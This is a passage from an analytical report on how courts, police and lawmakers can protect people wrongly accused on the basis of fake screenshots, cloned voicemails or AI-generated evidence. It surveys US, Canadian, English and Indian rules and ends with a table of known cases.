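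A separate duty to label deepfakes visibly also began on August 2. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes a voluntary code that sets out how companies can meet these duties. The Commission has since assessed the code as adequate for showing compliance, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*. But the duty to label deepfakes doesn't apply to people using AI for purely personal purposes, so it probably doesn't cover most angry former partners.

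California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on August 2. It applies to publicly accessible services with more than one million monthly users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). These services must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio they generate, and offer users a visible one. They must also provide a free detection tool, according to National Law Review. Under California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), the hidden disclosure should include the time of creation where feasible. That could be very useful, since the age of Brooke Schinault's picture of an intruder contradicted her story.

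The later requirements of California's law have not taken effect. Starting January 1, 2027, large platforms must check content for provenance data, according to a summary published by CalMatters. Camera and phone makers must offer hidden disclosures on devices they first produce for sale in the state in 2028 or later. The California law does not cover text, and neither law can stop someone from making a fake with an ordinary image editor.

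### The best protection against a fake screenshot

The most useful check for a person accused on the basis of a screenshot is to examine a copy of the message database from the accuser's phone. This exposes a false contact name or a fabricated thread, which has no matching messages in the database. It also identifies the service that carried the message, so investigators know which company to ask for records. Content credentials and watermarks help much less, because nobody expects a real screenshot to have either.

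Company records are the best check when the message is real but the sender is false, as in the case of Louis Jolly. Neither side can edit these records. For an ordinary text, Paul can get the log from his own phone company, and this is the best protection he can arrange for himself. Police can make Karen hand over her phone more easily than he can. If she has replaced it, and the screenshot shows an encrypted message from an app that keeps few records, these methods may all fail to clear him.

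## Procedures that could protect the wrongly accused

Paul can't make Karen hand over her phone, so he depends on police, prosecutors and judges, who can. American law gives them ample power to check a disputed message or recording, but little duty to do so before trial.

### Before an arrest

Police could expose many fake screenshots in about five minutes. An officer can ask the accuser to open the thread on the phone, tap the contact's name to see the number, and scroll up to see whether the earlier messages fit with those in the screenshot. This would expose a screenshot of a thread that isn't on the phone, or messages from a second phone whose number was saved under the accused person's name. It would not expose a spoofed number, so the officer should also ask the phone company to preserve its records.

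The Constitution does not require any of this. In *District of Columbia v. Wesby* (2018), the Supreme Court held that officers who have probable cause don't need to rule out a suspect's innocent explanation. A duty to check would have to come from a state law or a police department's own policy. Detroit adopted such a policy for facial recognition in 2024 to settle a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested. Its officers may no longer arrest anyone on a face match alone, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one. A department could similarly require officers to see the message itself, or a company's record of it, before making an arrest based on a screenshot. The rule would need an exception for immediate danger.

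Nobody has measured how many false arrests police would prevent by checking accusers' stories against other evidence, but the known cases are encouraging. Officers made these checks in St. Petersburg and Lake Mary, Florida, and no innocent person went to jail.

When police apply for a warrant, the judge can ask about the source too. *Assessing digital & AI evidence in warrant applications*, a short guide for judges from the National Center for State Courts, calls for closer scrutiny of digital information when they must decide quickly or without hearing the suspect. The most useful question is probably whether the officer has seen the message on the phone that received it. But the guide isn't binding, and if police arrest someone without a warrant, no judge reviews the evidence until afterwards.

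### The original phone or file

*Deepfakes on trial* (Runyon, 2025) reports that Maura Grossman suggests judges ask whether an item is too good to be true, whether the original file or device is missing, and whether the explanation for its absence is complicated or implausible. Karen's voicemail looks suspicious on the first two points. But the explanation for the missing phone is plausible, because people often replace their phones, and by the trial nobody can examine the old one.

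Police have little legal incentive to secure a phone early. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), police had failed to refrigerate clothing that might have cleared a man accused of sexually assaulting a child. The Supreme Court held that failing to preserve potentially useful evidence violates due process only if police act in bad faith. DNA testing cleared Larry Youngblood in 2000. Paul's position is even weaker than Youngblood's was, because the police never had possession of Karen's phone.

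Police could copy the disputed conversation, including the phone numbers and times, on the day of the complaint and ask the accuser to keep the phone. Copying one conversation takes little effort and is much less intrusive than copying everything on the phone, which matters to people who have received real threats.

### Disclosure and notice

Disclosure helps most if it comes before a plea. Texas changed its law in 2013, after Michael Morton spent nearly 25 years in prison for a murder he did not commit. Prosecutors there must open most of their file to the defence on request, and both sides must put on record what they have disclosed before a judge accepts a guilty plea. A 2016 survey of lawyers by Jenia Turner and Allison Redlich compared North Carolina, where prosecutors open their files, with Virginia, where they did not have to. It found that prosecutors in North Carolina disclosed more,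 and that defendants there seemed better informed when they pleaded guilty. This is decent evidence that the practice works, though it depends on lawyers' own accounts.

When a recording is disputed, the prosecution should disclose the file as the device stored it, with its metadata, not just a printout or a converted copy. If police collected only a screenshot, disclosing it early won't help much.

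Requiring the defence to give notice of its evidence is more controversial. The public broadcaster RNZ (2026) reported that New Zealand officials told a committee of MPs in February 2026 that "the real challenge" was defence evidence, because the defence does not have to warn prosecutors in time for them to check it. The committee discussed whether to change the law. A notice rule would slightly weaken an innocent defendant's position by revealing his case, but it would give police a reason to look for a forgery while the records still exist.

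### A hearing and an expert

A judge can hold a hearing on authenticity before the trial, without the jury, in perhaps half a day. The main benefit is that Paul's lawyer can question Karen under oath about the phone, so both sides know how strong the evidence is before they discuss a plea. The judge may still have to admit Karen's voicemail, because the threshold is low. Judge Erica Yew of California, who worries about defendants having to prove a negative, told Runyon that judges should order witnesses to appear in person where necessary. In *Mendones*, that would have meant producing Geri Haas herself instead of videos of her.

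A hearing is much more useful to a defendant who has an expert. In *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a state must give a poor defendant access to a psychiatrist if his sanity is likely to be a significant issue at trial. Many courts have extended this to other experts, but the Supreme Court has never clearly done so. In *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985), it upheld a refusal to pay for fingerprint and ballistics experts because the defendant had not explained why he needed them. This is a serious problem for Paul, who may need an expert to find the signs of fakery that would persuade a judge to pay for one.

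The federal rules, as written, are more generous. A defence lawyer can ask the judge, without prosecutors present, to fund an expert, but has to show that the expert is necessary. A right to an expert helps a defendant only if the lawyer knows about it, however. Anthony Ray Hinton spent almost 30 years on death row in Alabama after his lawyer hired a firearms expert he knew was inadequate. The lawyer wrongly believed that the state would pay no more than $1,000. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2015 because their own experts could not match the bullets to the gun.

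A judge can also appoint a neutral expert, as NCSC's *AI-generated evidence* recommends when authenticity is unclear. The court then has expert evidence from someone other than a well-funded police laboratory, even if the defense has no expert. But a neutral expert works for the court and won't help Paul's lawyer prepare to cross-examine the prosecution's witness.

Free software won't replace these experts soon. Grossman helps lead a Canadian team building a detection tool for courts, in which several algorithms vote on whether an item is AI-generated. Loriggio (2026) reports in *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'* that Grossman tried the tool twice in real situations, and both times the algorithms' results differed too much to be useful.

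### Corroboration

Lawmakers could require independent evidence before a court convicts anyone on a disputed recording. American law already has a narrow rule of this kind. In *Opper v. United States* (1954), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors need independent evidence to support a defendant's out-of-court admission. The rule could help someone accused of burglary on the basis of a fake confession, but it would not help Paul, because prosecutors treat his supposed threat as the crime itself, not an admission of one.

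Scotland goes much further and generally requires two independent sources for each essential fact in a criminal case. A 2011 review by the judge Lord Carloway examined serious cases that Scottish prosecutors had dropped for lack of evidence, and found that more than half would have had a reasonable prospect of conviction without this rule. Some of those suspects may have been innocent, but the review suggests that a general rule would keep many real victims' cases from being prosecuted.

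It seems better to require supporting evidence only when the accuser supplied the recording, the accused denies under oath that it is genuine, and nobody can examine the original. The evidence would have to come from someone other than the accuser, who could fake a text or a photograph as easily as a voicemail. A phone company's log would be enough.

### Instructions to the jury

Jury instructions are the safeguard courts could adopt most easily, because giving one takes a judge only a few minutes. NCSC's *AI evidence in jury trials* suggests that courts may need updated instructions. No direct evidence shows that these would help jurors tell fakes from real recordings, and the closest comparison is discouraging.

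New Jersey's courts adopted a detailed jury instruction in 2012 on why eyewitnesses make mistakes. Athan Papailiou and colleagues tested it in 2015 on people who watched a mock trial with either a strong or a weak identification. The instruction made them less willing to convict in both versions, but did not help them tell good evidence from bad.

A general warning about deepfakes could easily do the same. Matthewman, a federal magistrate judge in Florida who supports new rules on AI evidence, told LaGrone that jurors might refuse to trust any audio or video, even legitimate recordings. An instruction limited to the disputed recording is more likely to help.

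### What prosecutors must disclose and correct

In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the defendant and could affect the result. Later cases extended this to evidence that undermines a witness's credibility and to evidence that only the police know about. If a detective learned that Karen had once faked a text, prosecutors would have to tell Paul before trial, even if the detective never told the prosecutors.

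*Napue v. Illinois* (1959) also forbids prosecutors to use testimony they know is false, or to leave it uncorrected. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Glossip v. Oklahoma* (2025). Richard Glossip was on death row for arranging his employer's murder, and the only direct evidence that he had arranged it came from the killer, Justin Sneed. Sneed told the jury he had never seen a psychiatrist, but a jail psychiatrist had treated him for bipolar disorder. The Court found that prosecutors knew the testimony was false and ordered a new trial.

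*Glossip* is useful to a person like Paul because Sneed's credibility was important to the case, so his lie mattered even though it was not about the murder. If Karen falsely testified that her old phone was lost, and the prosecutor knew that she had sold it the day after police asked about it, the prosecutor would have to correct her, even without proof that the voicemail was fake.

These duties have a large gap, however. *Napue* covers only what prosecutors know, so it doesn't apply when a forger fools them. The police must disclose what they have found under *Brady*, but they don't have to look for anything, so a detective who never requests the phone records has no records to disclose. A duty to check the source of evidence would therefore probably protect more people than a stricter duty of disclosure.

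### Punishing fabricators and reopening convictions

Most places already have severe penalties for fabricating evidence. In the United States, someone who falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation can face 20 years in prison. In England, a party who falsely vouches for a forged document in a civil case can be jailed for up to two years for contempt, and some forgers could face up to ten years under the Fraud Act, according to Norfolk Chamber's *Keeping it AI-uthentic in court*.

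Longer prison sentences for fabricating evidence would probably achieve little. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the likelihood of getting caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. Penalties also put honest accusers at risk if police mistake real evidence for a fake, as they probably did in Raffaela Spone's case.

If every other safeguard fails, the convicted person has to reopen the case. In federal court, a defendant normally has three years after the verdict to seek a new trial based on new evidence, and generally can't use that rule after pleading guilty. Other routes exist, but they are narrow. A 2013 Texas law offers a promising model by letting people challenge convictions when new scientific evidence becomes available. A better method of detecting voice clones might qualify. The original file would still have to exist, so police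 should store it for as long as the sentence lasts.

### What the states have adopted

The Louisiana Legislature's *HB178* (2025) requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before offering it. The governor signed it on June 11, 2025, and it took effect that August. A lawyer violates the rule by offering evidence that they "knew or should have known" was false or manipulated without disclosing this.

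Mondaq's *AI meets the courtroom* calls the Louisiana law the first inclusive statewide framework for AI-generated evidence, which seems overstated for a single paragraph. The law is in the state's code of civil procedure, so it suits custody disputes better than criminal trials. It also doesn't bind witnesses or people who represent themselves. Still, it imposes almost no burden, and it gives lawyers a good reason to ask to see a client's phone.

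California has not adopted a rule. In 2025 its legislature passed a bill, SB 11, that would have required the Judicial Council, the policymaking body for the state's courts, to study AI evidence and develop any rules it thought necessary. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October over a separate part about consumer warnings. The council's AI task force has been developing guidance anyway, according to the National Center for State Courts.

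Utah was early to consider following the federal drafts. In January 2025, the Utah Supreme Court Rules of Evidence Committee's *Meeting Agenda* (2025) listed state versions of Rules 707 and 901 as "in draft". Neither appears to have taken effect.

In Florida, Melissa Sims is campaigning for "Melissa's Law", a proposal to prevent arrests based on unverified AI evidence. The AI Incident Database lists several articles about her efforts, but there is no sign that the legislature has passed such a law. Florida's Supreme Court adopted AI rules in June 2026 that require lawyers and people who represent themselves to certify that what they cite exists and is accurate (LaGrone, 2026, *Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse*). These rules address legal citations invented by chatbots, so they would not have kept Sims out of jail.

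### Canada's guidance for judges

On October 20, 2026, the Canadian Judicial Council published guidance on digital evidence that includes checklists for different kinds of AI evidence, according to *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026). The guidance explains how existing law applies, but it does not bind judges.

*What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) says the council tells judges to notice careful phrases from witnesses, such as "I received this video from another person". A witness who says this can show that the file exists but can't vouch for what it shows. The council also wants the parties to preserve original files and disclose them early when they can expect a dispute.

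The guidance requires support for a claim that an item is fake, but that support can include a missing original or someone's motive to fabricate the item. Paul could offer both without an expert. The guidance helps him more than the American draft Rule 901(c), which does not specify whether such facts would be enough.

However, the guidance is only for federally appointed judges, as Vernier (2026) reports in *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge*. Provincially appointed judges hear most Canadian criminal cases.

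Ontario is also preparing civil rules. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that evidence would be presumed inadmissible once a court found it to be undisclosed AI-generated material. The draft had gone to the province's attorney general, and revised text was expected in November 2026. The presumption would apply only after the court had answered the hardest question, which is whether the item is fake.

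### England's presumption and the Post Office convictions

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in post offices, mostly of theft or false accounting. The evidence came from Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system that could show nonexistent shortfalls.

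The presumption left the defendants to find faults in a system they could not inspect. Seema Misra, who ran a post office in Surrey, hired an expert, but the Post Office did not give him the records he needed. In 2010 a judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The convictions also happened because the Post Office, which brought most of the prosecutions itself, failed to disclose faults it knew about. Judges began quashing the convictions in 2020, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute, because reviewing them one at a time was too slow.

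In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption. No replacement appears to have taken effect yet. In its reply, PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project at Northumbria University, proposed distinguishing the direct output of a computer process from a recording of something a person did. That distinction makes sense for Horizon, but a cloned voicemail is software output presented to the court as a recording of a person, so rules that cover only software output would probably miss it.

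### India's certificate

Indian courts generally require a certificate before they accept a copy of an electronic record. In *Arjun Panditrao Khotkar v. Kailash Kushanrao Gorantyal* (2020), India's Supreme Court confirmed that the certificate is mandatory unless the owner brings the original device to court and testifies about it. A new evidence law, in force since July 2024, requires both the person in charge of the device and an expert to sign the certificate, which includes the file's hash.

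The rule can exclude strong evidence for a formal reason. In *Ravinder Singh v. State of Punjab* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to consider phone call records because prosecutors had no certificate for them. It acquitted a man convicted of murdering two children, though the other evidence against him was weak.

The certificate would offer less protection against a forger. Karen could sign the certificate for her own phone, and an expert could truthfully record the hash of a fake voicemail. But the expert would probably ask to see the phone, and Karen would have to explain why she no longer had it.

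### Trusting records or demanding proof

These systems differ mainly in who loses when nobody can establish where a record came from. The accused loses if courts trust records by default, but if courts demand proof first, the loser is whoever relies on the record, who may be a victim or a defendant with a real alibi.

From 1986 to 2000, a statute in England required proof that a computer had been working properly before a court could accept its records in a criminal case. The requirement soon became easy to meet. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the country's highest court let a store detective vouch for a shop's tills. Parliament repealed the requirement because it caused a lot of trouble and caught few errors. Demanding proof from everyone tends to produce routine certificates, which can make a bad record look more reliable than it is.

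English civil procedure offers a better compromise. A party normally accepts that the other side's documents are authentic, but can serve a notice requiring the other side to prove a document's authenticity at trial. The International Bar Association's *Authenticity of disclosed documents and AI* discusses this notice as a safeguard against AI forgeries. The party serving the notice doesn't have to prove a forgery first, and nobody spends money proving the many documents that both sides accept.

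A criminal court could adapt the idea by trusting a record until the accused made a specific denial on oath and pointed to one checkable fact or a missing original. The party who controlled the phone or file would then have to produce it or explain its absence, which puts the work on the person best able to do it. The same rule would apply to Paul if prosecutors challenged his concert video. That is fair, since he would have the phone that recorded it.

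### Delay, money and victims with only a screenshot

These procedures face serious practical objections. In 2022, inspectors found that police in England and Wales had more than 25,000 devices waiting for examination. If every disputed message had to be examined in a laboratory, innocent people would wait in jail for the results. Police should therefore look at the message thread on the day of the complaint and send the phone to a laboratory only if a specific dispute remains.

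Costs are hardest on people without lawyers. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Deepfakes in Courtrooms* points out that people who represent themselves may also not know how to authenticate what they submit. In a protective order case, that person could be the frightened applicant or the innocent person she accuses. A judge can help either one by asking to see the phone the evidence came from.

The strongest objection to an inflexible rule against screenshots is that some genuine victims can offer only a screenshot. An abuser may have smashed the phone or set his messages to disappear. A victim may also have good reasons not to hand over a phone that contains her medical details or messages to her lawyer. Such a rule would leave these victims without usable evidence, and abusers would soon learn to destroy phones.

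The amount of proof required should depend on what the court or police will do with it. A screenshot and a sworn statement can be enough for a short order to stay away, which does limited harm if the accusation is false. Before police jail someone, they should at least look for the message itself or ask why it is missing. A conviction should require evidence from outside the accuser's control, unless there is a believable reason for its absence and the accuser's account holds up under questioning. Some real abusers would still escape conviction, and some innocent people would still be under orders they don't deserve. For someone like Sims, such an order can make the next accusation more dangerous.

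### Which safeguard would have worked

In most of the known cases, a simple check of the source would have helped more than a new rule of evidence, though this is an estimate. The known cases probably make the safeguards look better than they are, since these cases became public only because someone found or alleged a problem.

| Case | What would probably have exposed the problem | When | What happened |
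|---|---|---|---|
| Louis Jolly: threats from fake accounts | Instagram's records of who opened the accounts | Before the second arrest, if not the first | Police arrested him six times |
| Eric Eiswert: cloned voice | Tracing the email that spread the clip | Within weeks, though probably not before the school sent him home | Police made an arrest after three months |
| Melissa Sims: disputed text, forgery unproved | Her former partner's phone and the phone company's log | Before the second arrest | She went to jail, and prosecutors later dropped the charge |
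| Texas informant: false audiovisual evidence | Perhaps the original recording and independent corroboration | Before the indictment | A grand jury indicted an innocent person |
| Brooke Schinault: AI photograph of an intruder | The date of the original file | The same day | Police exposed the story |
| Lake Mary patrol car: alleged AI video | The shop's surveillance footage | Before any search for suspects | Police exposed the story |
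| *Mendones*: fake witness videos | Requiring the witness to appear in person | As soon as the plaintiffs filed the videos | The judge noticed before trial |
| Raffaela Spone: probably real video called fake | Examining the girls' phones and earlier posts | Before prosecutors announced a deepfake | Two months later, the district attorney admitted that police could not confirm the video was fake |
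| Max Amyda: video the court accepted, no evidence of fakery | A defence expert might have tested his claim, but without the device might not have settled it | Before trial | The jury convicted him |
| Gabriel Horcasitas: openly AI-made video | Advance notice and a defence objection | Before sentencing | An appeals court threw out the sentence |
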